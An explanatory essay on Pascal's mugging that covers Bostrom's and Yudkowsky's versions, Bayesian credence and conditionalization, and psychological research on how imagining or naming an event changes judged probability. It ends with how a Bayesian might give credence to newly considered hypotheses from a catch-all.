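# Does considering a hypothesis make it more probable? Imagination, credence and Pascal's mugging

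## The mugging and the reasoning behind it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger with no credible powers promises or threatens something so vast that even slight belief in his story seems to justify giving him what he wants. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued for belief in God as the best available bet. Philosophers use the case to test the prevailing theory of rational choice. It also raises the question of whether a scenario becomes more probable, or more relevant to what a person should do, because someone has thought of it.

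The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three-page dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger stops Pascal in an alley, discovers that he has forgotten his gun, and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again at ten times the contents. The mugger asks how probable it is that he will keep his promise. Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that his guess was about a return of 100 livres on the 10 in his wallet. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres, and doubts that the man owns that much.

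So the mugger switches from money to happiness, claiming to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of it. This Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, puts no upper limit on how good things can be, and neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future. He gives a probability of one in a quadrillion that the man has magic powers, and one in 10 quadrillion that he both has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger makes his offer only after hearing these figures. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair deal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal calculates an expected return of 100 happy days, or a gain of 99 after subtracting the day the wallet is worth. He can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

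The mugger's argument depends heavily on the order of his questions. Pascal's confidence fell as the prize rose in the round about livres, but in the round about magic he commits to a probability before he hears the prize. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue with a Pascal who notices this. He declines to quote odds in advance and compares the exchange to a contest to name the higher number, which the player who goes second can always win.

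Bostrom took the name from *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In the post, the stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each further arrow in this notation repeats the operation before it. So 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is too much larger for any useful comparison.

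Yudkowsky posed the case as a problem for an AI that sets its starting probabilities by an approximation to Solomonoff induction. This is a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Most people would dismiss the mugger, but an AI not programmed to do the same would multiply the threat's probability by its size. Because a threat can grow in size much faster than its description grows in length, the product would outweigh everything else in the AI's calculations. Yudkowsky had no solution in 2007, but he wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

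Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's figures were too small to show the difficulty. A thousand quadrillion is 10^18, and in *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky (2013) was willing to assign a probability below one in 10^18 to a random person being the lord of a simulated world. That is low enough to reject the offer as stated, though Bostrom's mugger had already raised his offer once and could have raised it again. In Bostrom's version, the probability does not fall in proportion as the prize grows because Pascal has already given a figure, whereas in Yudkowsky's a general rule for assigning probabilities keeps it from doing so.

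### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Bayesians hold that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability, so her credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes their rule for changing credences, conditionalization, as a two-step procedure. When a person learns some evidence, she drops to zero her credence in every possibility the evidence excludes, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Her new credence in a hypothesis then equals her old credence in it given that evidence. The credence she started with is called her prior.

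Suppose that Anna, walking home, wonders whether her flatmate is in. He is at home one evening in five, so her prior is 0.2. From the street she sees that the kitchen light is on. When he is in, the light is on nine times out of ten; when he is out, he has forgotten to switch it off 15 times out of 100. Over 100 evenings, then, he is in on 20, with the light on for 18 of them, and out on 80, with the light on for 12. The lit window rules out the 70 dark evenings. Of the 30 that remain he is at home on 18, and Anna's credence should rise to 0.6. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

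Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.6

Here H is the hypothesis that he is in, E is the lit window, and the upright bar means "given". The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the lit window this is 0.9 / 0.15, or 6, so odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

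If Anna is one street further back, where she cannot see the window, she can picture her flatmate at the stove in as much detail as she likes without ruling out any evenings. On the usual reading of conditionalization, a person who learns nothing rescales her credences by a factor of 1, so they stay the same. Anna's credence should therefore still be 0.2 after she pictures him.

A very low prior does not by itself make a belief unreasonable. As *Pascal's Muggle* points out, anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had a prior of about one in a million. She is right to believe it, because what she saw is more than a million times as probable if that sequence came up as it is if it did not. Bostrom's Pascal is odd because he acts without such strong evidence. When he hands over the wallet, his credence is still one in 10 quadrillion,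 and he is all but certain that the man is lying.

He pays because he chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over the action's possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars on heads. A player has an even chance of gaining two dollars or losing one, so the expected gain is fifty cents, and someone who values money at face value should play. The mugger's offer has the same form, with a far smaller probability and a far larger prize. Maximizing expected utility is the prevailing account of rational choice, though the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

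### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the reasoning that costs Pascal his wallet looks like this.

1. Pascal considers a scenario in which he hands over his wallet and the stranger gives him N happy days in return.
2. He cannot rule the scenario out, so he gives it a credence, p, which is above zero.
3. The stranger can name any N he likes, and so can make p × N larger than the value of the wallet.
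4. Paying now has a higher expected utility than refusing, and Pascal maximizes expected utility. He pays.

Every step rests on a disputable assumption. In step 2 the mugger gets Pascal to admit that the story is possible, then rules out a credence of exactly zero. Hiller and Hasan have their mugger state this as the principle that whatever is metaphysically possible must have some probability. Step 3 assumes that Pascal's utility is unbounded, meaning that for any outcome there is another that is better by any chosen amount. It also assumes that p does not shrink as fast as N grows, though Pascal denied this when the prize was in livres. Step 4 compares paying with refusing on the assumption that refusing could not bring an equally extraordinary reward.

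Over the four steps, the scenario enters Pascal's calculation, but his credence in it never goes up. That credence only has to be above zero, and it may have been the same all along. Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once an agent has taken account of it in this way, whether or not he has brought it to mind individually. On this view, the stranger may not be necessary. A commenter on the forum post *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* doubts that a few easily made and familiar statements can change the probability much, and adds that anyone open to the argument could just as well mug himself. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue similarly suggests that the reader imagine that the next person he talks to is secretly the mugger, and give that person his wallet.

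### Pascal's wager and ordinary long shots

In the standard reconstruction of Pascal's original argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite value. Infinity times any positive number is still infinity, so anyone whose credence in God is above zero and not infinitesimal has infinite expected utility from wagering for God and finite expected utility from wagering against, whether that credence is one half or one in a trillion.

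In the mugging, the size of Pascal's credence matters. If it had been one in 10^19, the promise of 10^18 happy days would have been worth a tenth of a day to him, and he should have kept his wallet. The mugger has to find out the credence, or at least a lower bound on it, before he can offer a large enough reward. But because the reward is finite, he avoids objections that some critics make to the wager, such as that infinite utility makes no sense or that a human being could only finitely appreciate an infinite reward. Bostrom has his Pascal raise similar doubts just before the end, and the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite. The EA Forum's reference page *Pascal's mugging* accordingly treats the problem as separate from the known paradoxes of infinity.

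The name has also spread to cases with much less in common with the original. In *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, XiXiDu (2014) observed that people had begun to apply it to any scenario with a large payoff and a small or unstable probability. The post's examples were that particle collisions might carry moral weight, that cooling something to near absolute zero might be an existential risk, and that genetically modified crops might bring about ecological ruin. In the most popular reply, a commenter called jimrandomh said that none of these is a mugging as stated, because in a mugging the impact and the probability are linked in such a way that the agent can never ignore the claim, however improbable it is. Another commenter defended the looser use, arguing that multiplying a high utility by a low probability is an error in general. That cannot be right as it stands, since insurers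 do it every day and whether the product is large or small is a matter of arithmetic.

*Pascal's Muggle* has a sharper version of the complaint. Yudkowsky had come to regret the term "Pascal's mugging" because people were using it for the feeling of being mugged by a high-stakes charitable appeal, whatever the probabilities, and high stakes do not imply low probabilities. Low probabilities also differ in scale. One commenter on XiXiDu's post imagined a stranger offering a cup of water with a chemical in it that had harmed two out of 10,000 people. A chance of one in 10,000 is about that of 13 heads in a row, while the credence of Bostrom's Pascal is about that of 53. The figure for the water also comes from an actual count. *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, by Kaczmarek, compares a man who promises, for some pocket change, to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell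 to a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. The warlord's promises may be doubtful, but people have experience of warlords and medicines, and can ask how often such promises are kept.

### What "considering it raises its credence" might mean

People who are tempted by the mugger's argument sometimes explain why by saying that considering a scenario makes it more probable. This could mean any of three claims, which need different answers.

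The claim that considering a hypothesis makes it more probable could be about psychology, meaning that people judge an event more probable after imagining it. Experiments can test whether this happens and measure how large the effect is, but they cannot show that the change in judgement is reasonable. For example, Anna may feel surer that her flatmate is at home after picturing him at the stove, but she has learned nothing about where he is.

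It could instead be a claim about hypotheses that had no credence before. Before the mugging, Pascal had presumably never thought about Operators of the Seventh Dimension, so he had no credence in them. The mugger asks for one and he supplies it. His credence has not risen, because he had none before. Conditionalization does not cover this case, since it only rescales existing credences. A missing credence also differs from a credence of zero, which rescaling cannot raise. Some Bayesians allow such gaps and require only that a person's credences can be extended to further propositions without changing the ones she has, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This permits Pascal to have had no opinion about the Seventh Dimension, but it does not determine which credence he should adopt when he forms one.

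In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory, General Relativity, entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had made no new observation. So the rule that credences should not change without new evidence is too simple to be a general answer to the mugger. But the comparison does not help the mugger much, because Einstein had discovered that his theory explained a known fact, whereas the Seventh Dimension explains nothing that Pascal already knew.

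The claim could instead be about testimony, since Pascal has now observed someone assert the scenario. Bostrom's mugger concedes that his word is not conclusive but insists that it must count a little. It does only if the likelihood ratio favors the story, meaning that a man is more likely to tell it and ask for a wallet if it is true than if it is false. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader held that people are true to their word more often than chance would dictate, and another replied that the incentive to lie was too blatant for that to apply. Hiller and Hasan go further and argue that the request counts against the story, because a being with such powers would be unlikely to bother with Pascal's wallet.

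Considering a hypothesis for the first time and hearing someone assert it can happen separately. A man who makes up the Seventh Dimension himself may have to decide how probable it is, and may raise his estimate as he adds detail to the story, even though nobody has told him anything. A philosopher who has taught Bostrom's dialogue for years already has a credence in the mugger's story when a stranger in an alley recites it to her, so she only has to take into account that he said it.

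## What imagining an event does to people's probability judgements

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied smaller versions of what happens to the inventor of the Seventh Dimension, who grows surer of his own story. They have asked people to imagine election results, arrests, illnesses and meetings with friends, and then to judge how likely these events are. In most of the experiments, imagining an event made people judge it more likely. The exceptions involved events that people found hard to imagine or hard to believe, and they matter here because the mugger's story is both.

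### Imagined futures

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, reported two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did. In the other experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl, one of the prestigious games at the end of the season, but did not affect their predictions of the team's record.

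Every student in the election experiment had imagined either Carter or Ford winning, so the difference between the groups does not show how much either group's judgement had changed. Picturing a Carter victory may have made it seem more likely, or picturing a Ford victory may have made Carter's seem less likely. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) avoided this problem by including a control group. Rivadulla-Duró recounts in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (2025) that people who had pictured themselves winning a contest or being arrested were more inclined than the controls to believe that it would happen to them. Gregory and two other colleagues later got the same result with car accidents.

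In Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter's best-known experiment, some homeowners heard about the features of a cable television service, while others imagined themselves using it. When they had the chance to subscribe weeks later, 47.4 percent of those who had imagined using the service signed up, compared with 19.5 percent of those who had only heard about it. But subscribing is not a probability judgement, and imagining the service may simply have made people want it more. Rivadulla-Duró lists a change of attitude among the possible explanations.

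A similar caution applies to Craig Anderson's experiments of 1983, in which people imagined donating blood, changing their major or taking a vacation. The more often they imagined an action, the more their intentions shifted toward it. Imagining cannot make Carter president or bring the Seventh Dimension into existence, but a student who imagines giving blood may really become more likely to give it, and in that case her higher estimate is correct.

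Imagining an event can also make people think it less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) described an invented disease to students. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the description, those asked to imagine having the disease thought themselves more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely if they were hard to picture.

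These experiments used different events and different instructions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a person imagines the same scene repeatedly. Szpunar and Schacter tested this in *Get Real* (2013) with 30 students at Boston University. Each student listed 110 familiar people, 110 places and 110 objects, and the researchers combined the best of these at random. On each of 90 trials, a student saw one person, one place, one object and an emotional tone, and had 12.5 seconds to imagine a plausible encounter that might happen within five years. The next day, the students imagined half of these scenes three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 again and rated each one from 1 to 5 for plausibility, ease and other qualities. By then they had imagined half of the scenes once that day and the other half four times.

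| Tone of the scene | Plausibility, imagined once | Plausibility, imagined four times | Ease, imagined once | Ease, imagined four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 4.02 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 3.98 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

Repetition raised plausibility ratings by about a third of a point for positive scenes and half a point for negative ones. The effect sizes, which divide the average change by how much the change varied from student to student, were 0.72 and 0.89. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The small rise for neutral scenes could have been due to chance.

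After imagining a scene once, the students rated emotional scenes less plausible than neutral ones. This fits what they expected of their own lives. The researchers afterwards asked half of them about their next five years, and they expected only 18 percent of their experiences to be negative and 44 percent to be neutral. After four imaginings, the difference in plausibility had disappeared. Repetition raised unpleasant scenes to the level of neutral ones but did not make them seem probable, since the average rating was still below the middle of the scale.

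### Imagined pasts

The same kind of effect appears when people judge whether something has already happened to them. Psychologists call it imagination inflation, and Maryanne Garry and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 1996. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants rate on an 8-point scale how likely it is that each of 40 events happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, they imagine four of eight events they had rated as unlikely. The experimenter then pretends to have lost the original sheets and asks them to fill in the list again. In Garry's experiment, participants became more confident that the events they had imagined had happened. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, gives getting stuck in a tree and putting a hand through a window as typical items.

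Critics objected that ratings chosen for being low tend to rise on a second measurement because of regression toward the mean, which would produce some inflation even if imagining had no effect. Researchers can control for this by comparing imagined events with events from the same list that nobody imagined, because regression should raise both sets of ratings equally if they started equally low. Only the extra rise for the imagined events is evidence for imagination inflation.

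People can resist the effect with help. In an experiment by Stefanie Sharman and colleagues that Dudek and Polczyk describe, some participants imagined events from a first-person perspective, which makes them feel less like old memories. Others first answered a separate questionnaire about the same events, which gave them another explanation of why the events seemed familiar. Neither measure prevented inflation alone, but participants who had both showed none. Dudek and Polczyk's own experiment, a registered report with 279 participants, found no sign that people who distrust their memories are more susceptible.

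Cases in which someone else supplies the false event are closer to Pascal's mugging. In the "lost in the mall" experiment of 1995, researchers told participants about a made-up childhood episode of getting lost in a shopping mall. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, ran a preregistered replication and classified 35 percent of participants as reporting a false memory, compared with 25 percent in the original. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, other researchers re-examined the 2023 data and concluded that no participant had formed a fully false memory, since many described real events or expressed serious doubt about the invented details. The rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a false memory. In both versions an experimenter also vouched for the story, which makes it hard to separate the effect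 of imagining the event from that of being told it happened.

Some evidence suggests that people lose track of what they thought before they imagined something. In *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007) asked 48 students how many caffeinated soft drinks they had in a week. Over two later sessions, 27 of the students imagined replacing these drinks with caffeine-free ones, while the rest imagined replacing cigarettes. Two weeks after that, the caffeine group reported an average of 4.9 drinks a week, down from 9.0, while the cigarette group's average barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.0. When asked to recall their original answers, the caffeine group gave an average of 6.2.

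A further experiment compared imagining scenarios with only reading them. Students who imagined scenarios relevant to themselves lowered their reports from 11.1 soft drinks to 5.4, and remembered their first answer as 4.9. Students who only read such scenarios lowered theirs from 10.0 to 7.0, and remembered their first answer almost exactly, as 10.2. Some students may really have been drinking less, so the lower reports need not be mistakes, but those who imagined scenarios plainly misremembered their first answers. Thomas and colleagues did not test whether probability judgements behave the same way. If they do, a person could raise his credence in an event by imagining it, and then sincerely say that he had held the higher credence all along.

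### Why an imagined event seems more likely

The most common explanation is availability. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Someone estimating the divorce rate in her town may think of couples she knows and, if she quickly recalls several divorces, conclude that divorce is common. This is often sensible, since common things tend to be easy to recall, but it can mislead her when something other than frequency has made the examples easy to recall.

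A person who has imagined Carter's victory finds it easier to picture the next time, and takes this ease as a sign that the victory is likely. Carroll argues, in a passage that Rivadulla-Duró quotes, that an earlier example should make an event easier to picture "regardless of whether the event was imaginary or real". The person can know that he made the victory up and still find it easier to picture than Ford's.

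The disease experiment supports this explanation, because making the symptoms hard to picture reversed the effect. The table above fits it less well, since neutral scenes became about three-quarters of a point easier to imagine, yet their plausibility hardly moved. For emotional scenes, increases in plausibility across the 30 students correlated with increases in ease (0.42), detail (0.38) and, most strongly, emotional arousal (0.59). Szpunar and Schacter treat these figures cautiously because they are correlations between averages for each student, but they suggest that ease is at most part of the explanation.

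Another possibility is that people who imagine an event build a causal story that leads up to it. Someone who imagines Carter winning may think of the voters who would turn out for him and the states he would carry, and each of these then seems like a reason to expect a win. In earlier studies, people who were asked to explain hypothetical events came to see them as more likely, which Tešić and Hahn describe as a consistent result. They add that people more readily believe explanations with certain qualities, such as simplicity. Carroll tested the idea by asking some of his students to explain the imagined event as well as picture it, and this had no effect beyond that of imagining alone. The result does not rule out causal stories, since students told only to imagine a victory may have supplied reasons for it anyway.

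Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed both kinds of study and offered a single account of them. To explain or imagine a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence they have. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even if the task involves no pictures or stories.

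In terms of Bayes' theorem, the mistake is to use only half of the likelihood ratio. Suppose Anna sees a light in the kitchen window and assumes that her flatmate is at home. The light is just what she would expect. To get the other half of the ratio, she has to assume that he is out and ask how likely the light would be then. If he leaves it on as often when he is out as when he is in, it is no evidence that he is at home, even though it still fits her assumption.

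Rivadulla-Duró proposes a lower-level cause. In her account, associative memory processes mental images as if they were perceptions, without storing their source. She gives the example of a neighbor who gardens with a shovel at night. After repeatedly picturing him burying a corpse, she writes, she began to feel uneasy around him and to go to other neighbors when she was missing an ingredient, even though she knew she had no evidence against him.

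Rivadulla-Duró cites a more controlled test by Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo (2014). After a guided exercise in imagining an event, participants sorted sentences by pressing keys. They were faster when sentences about the imagined event shared a key with true sentences than when they shared one with false sentences, although they acknowledged that the event had not happened. Similarly, phobia patients who imagine harmless meetings with dogs become less afraid of real dogs. These findings show that imagining changes feelings and associations. Getting from an association to a credence takes a further step. To explain that step, Rivadulla-Duró proposes that people tend to assume their associations come from experience unless they have reason to think otherwise.

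A recent economic model instead addresses how people estimate a risk when they have almost no experience of it. In *Imagining the Future* (2025), Bordalo, Burro and colleagues propose that people simulate such an event from the experiences they recall. People recall an experience more readily if it is similar to the event or has occurred often. The more a recalled experience resembles the event, the easier it makes the event to simulate. But recalling one experience can crowd out another that would have helped more with the simulation. The same memory can therefore raise or lower an estimate, depending on what it displaces.

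The researchers developed the model to explain three surveys they ran in 2020, in which 4,525 Americans estimated how many people out of 1,000 infected with COVID would die. The average estimate for the general population was 8.6 percent and the median 3.3 percent, while scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68 percent. Respondents who had been in hospital within the past year for something other than COVID gave an average of 11.8 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for everyone else. In the model, this difference arises because a recent illness provides material for imagining a new one.

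Older people were less pessimistic about COVID. Respondents aged 18 to 30 put their own risk of dying if infected at 8 percent on average, when it was about 0.01 percent. Those over 69 put theirs at 3.6 percent, when it was about 4.7 percent. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people recall many troubles they have survived, most of them unlike COVID, and that these memories make it harder to imagine dying from the disease.

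People who have been in hospital differ from others in many ways, so the surveys alone cannot establish the cause. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on estimates of the risk of a severe cyberattack, in which they prompted some participants to recall particular experiences. The reminders changed people's estimates, which should not happen if people already use everything relevant in their memories. Reminders raised estimates more when the experience was more similar to a cyberattack, even if it had nothing to do with computers, and they weakened the influence of other experiences.

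In this model, unlike with availability alone, the mugger can change Pascal's estimate without supplying any evidence, by changing what Pascal remembers. Reminding Pascal of someone who kept an improbable promise should raise his estimate, and reminding him of a confidence trickster should lower it.

### Naming one possibility out of many

People can also come to think an event more likely without picturing it at all. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe a general tendency to overestimate hypothetical outcomes, and note that merely specifying one is enough to make it seem more likely. The best-known account is support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler, who had written the 1991 review, published in 1994. Its central idea is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. When someone compares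 a hypothesis A with an alternative B, the judgement follows this formula:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems, given how A is described. Splitting a broad category into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its total support. The names remind people of cases they had overlooked and lead them to give more weight to cases they had thought of only vaguely.

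Suppose someone asks Anna whether her flatmate will be late for dinner. She finds 3 units of support for his being late and 7 for his being on time, so she answers 3/10, or 30 percent. Now suppose she is asked instead whether he will be late because of a delayed train, because of work or for any other reason. She finds 2 units of support for the train, 2 for work and 1 for everything else. That makes 5 units against the same 7 for his being on time, so her answer rises to 5/12, or about 42 percent. Both questions are about the same event, so the laws of probability require the same answer to both.

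Tversky and Koehler found this pattern when they asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who considered natural causes as a whole gave them an average probability of 58 percent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, giving them 22, 18 and 33 percent, a total of 73 percent.

Conversely, leaving possibilities out makes people judge them less probable. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems", the catch-all for causes not listed. Another version left out three branches that had together received 39 percent. People who saw this version should have put about 47 percent under the catch-all, but they put only 14 percent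 there. They gave most of the missing probability to the causes that were still listed.

Before he met the mugger, Pascal might have had some tiny credence that the world contains forces entirely outside his experience. That credence would have covered countless stories, including the one about the Seventh Dimension. Once the mugger tells him that story, Pascal may give it far more than its share, without lowering his credence in the others. Whether a rational person should give a newly considered hypothesis any credence of its own is a separate question.

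Unpacking a category into examples can also lower its judged probability. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues showed that this happens when the examples are untypical. People gave a lower probability of death from disease when the question listed a few diseases that are uncommon causes of death and then "any other disease" than when it mentioned disease alone. Weak examples seem to draw attention away from strong ones. A mugger who gave the Seventh Dimension as an example of a strange force might therefore make Pascal more skeptical of strange forces in general.

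### Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

All this assumes that a person can consider a hypothesis without believing it, even if considering it later affects her judgement. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that, at first, she cannot. He contrasted two accounts of belief that he attributed to Descartes and Spinoza. In the Cartesian account, people understand a claim and then decide whether to accept or reject it. In the Spinozan account, which Gilbert defended, understanding a claim includes accepting it. Rejecting it is a separate step that requires effort, and people who are tired or distracted may never take it.

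The main evidence came from an experiment that Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone published in 1990. Participants read statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star". Shortly after each statement, they learned whether it was true or false. On some trials they also had to respond to a tone at this point, which interrupted their thinking. In a later test, interruption made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not to remember true statements as false. If people neither believed nor disbelieved new claims until they had judged them, one would expect interruption to cause both kinds of error.

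In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov pointed out that the Hopi statements tell people almost nothing if they are false. Someone who learns that a monishna is not a star still has little idea what it is, so she has little to remember except the original statement. Other statements are informative even if false, since learning that a man is not generous tells her something about him. When Hasson and his colleagues used statements of this kind, interruption no longer made people remember false statements as true.

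Marion Vorms and colleagues tested a different limitation in *Plausibility Matters* (2022). Participants in the original Hopi experiment did not know what a monishna was, so every statement was about as believable as any other. Vorms and her colleagues preregistered a replication that also varied how plausible the statements were. The bias toward "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people instead seemed to take as false from the start. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's account, in which people accept every claim before assessing it.

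Even if Gilbert is right that people at first believe whatever they understand, this would help the mugger little. Bostrom's Pascal has plenty of time to reject the story, and does, giving it a credence of one in 10 quadrillion. The Hopi experiments also tested whether people remembered a label of "true" or "false", not how confident they were. Rivadulla-Duró's account of imagination is more modest. She holds that imagining something does not incline people to believe it the way seeing it does, and that the effects of imagining come from changed associations.

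### From percentages to quadrillionths

None of these experiments measured a change in a probability as small as Pascal's. Respondents to the COVID surveys estimated deaths per 1,000 infections. Szpunar and Schacter asked how plausible their scenes were instead of how likely, because likelihood ratings for such novel events might all have bunched at the bottom of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, one in a million and one in 10 quadrillion would both be rated 1.

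Imagining an event might multiply a person's odds by some factor, or it might add a certain number of percentage points, and the results fit both possibilities. For a candidate with an even chance of winning, the two can look the same, since doubling the odds takes his chance from 50 to about 67 percent, and so does adding 17 points. But the mugger's claim starts with a tiny probability, so doubling the odds would leave it tiny, while adding 17 points would raise it to about 17 percent.

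If imagining the Seventh Dimension doubled Pascal's credence, it would rise from one to two in 10 quadrillion. The expected return on his wallet would rise from 100 happy days to 200, but he would hand the wallet over either way. A more skeptical Pascal, with a credence of one in 10^19, would expect a fifth of a happy day instead of a tenth, and would still keep a wallet worth one happy day to him. Doubling the credence changes the decision only when the expected return was already close to the wallet's value, and the mugger could produce the same change by doubling the number of happy days he promises.

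If imagining added even one percentage point, Pascal's credence would become about one in a hundred, a hundred trillion times what it was. The mugger would then need to promise only a little over 100 happy days to get the wallet. It is hard to believe that imagining stories like the mugger's has so large an effect, since anyone who read fantasy novels would soon give serious credence to dragons. But this argument rests on everyday observation, and the experiments do not establish how the effect shrinks as the starting probability falls.

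There is some reason to doubt that imagining the mugger's promise would raise Pascal's credence in it at all. Students who struggled to picture an inflamed liver thought the disease less likely, and people who read implausible statements tended to treat them as false. Thomas and colleagues also cite evidence that imagining an event is less likely to distort memory when the event is implausible. Pascal can easily picture a man returning to the alley with a reward, but he can hardly picture a thousand quadrillion happy days or say what an Operator of the Seventh Dimension would look like.

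Almost everything people imagined in these experiments was also of a familiar kind. The students had never heard of the invented disease, but they knew about diseases in general and could judge this one by comparison. Pascal has no similar cases with which to compare the Seventh Dimension.

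## What a Bayesian should do with a hypothesis not considered before

Anna's credence that her flatmate is at home should not change when she merely pictures him there. The same holds for an ideal agent who already has a credence in every hypothesis, including the Seventh Dimension. If she spends an afternoon thinking about it, she can conditionalize only on something of which she was already certain, such as that the Seventh Dimension either exists or does not. If H is the hypothesis and T is this empty truth, then

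Cr(H | T) = Cr(H & T) / Cr(T) = Cr(H) / 1 = Cr(H)

She has also learned that the thought occurred to her, but this is evidence for the Seventh Dimension only if people are more likely to have such thoughts when it exists.

Yudkowsky's AI comes close to this ideal, because Solomonoff induction gives a prior to every hypothesis that a computer program can describe. Considering the mugger's threat should not change the AI's credence in it, which was already too high for a threat of that size.

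People have not considered every possible hypothesis. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had never even considered special relativity, as Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Philosophers call coming to consider a new possibility "awareness growth". Conditionalization cannot produce it, because conditionalization can rule out hypotheses a person has already considered but cannot add new ones. And if her credences in those hypotheses already add up to 1, there is no credence left for a new one.

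### Taking the newcomer's share from the catch-all

One remedy is to keep some credence in reserve. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explanations considered so far is true. A new explanation then takes its credence from the catch-all, which John Earman called "shaving off" in 1992. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) quotes Earman's description of the catch-all as a "well" of probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet.

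Suppose Pascal sees a man waiting in an alley and wonders what he is after. Pascal gives a credence of 0.66 to the man being a robber, 0.33 to his being a beggar and 0.01 to the catch-all hypothesis that he is something else. Before the man speaks, it occurs to Pascal that the man might be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. Pascal gives this a credence of 0.000001 and subtracts it from the catch-all, which falls to 0.009999. His credences that the man is a robber or a beggar stay the same.

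This bookkeeping prevents the mistake that support theory predicts, in which naming one strange possibility raises the total probability given to strange possibilities. Here the total stays at 0.01, and the possibility Pascal has named gets a small part of it.

Unless Pascal learns something, all the strange stories he might ever think of, including the Seventh Dimension, can have a total probability of at most 0.01, the probability of the catch-all. If he gave each one a probability of one in a million, he would use up the catch-all after 10,000 stories. He could go on inventing stories indefinitely, so the probabilities he gives them must eventually shrink.

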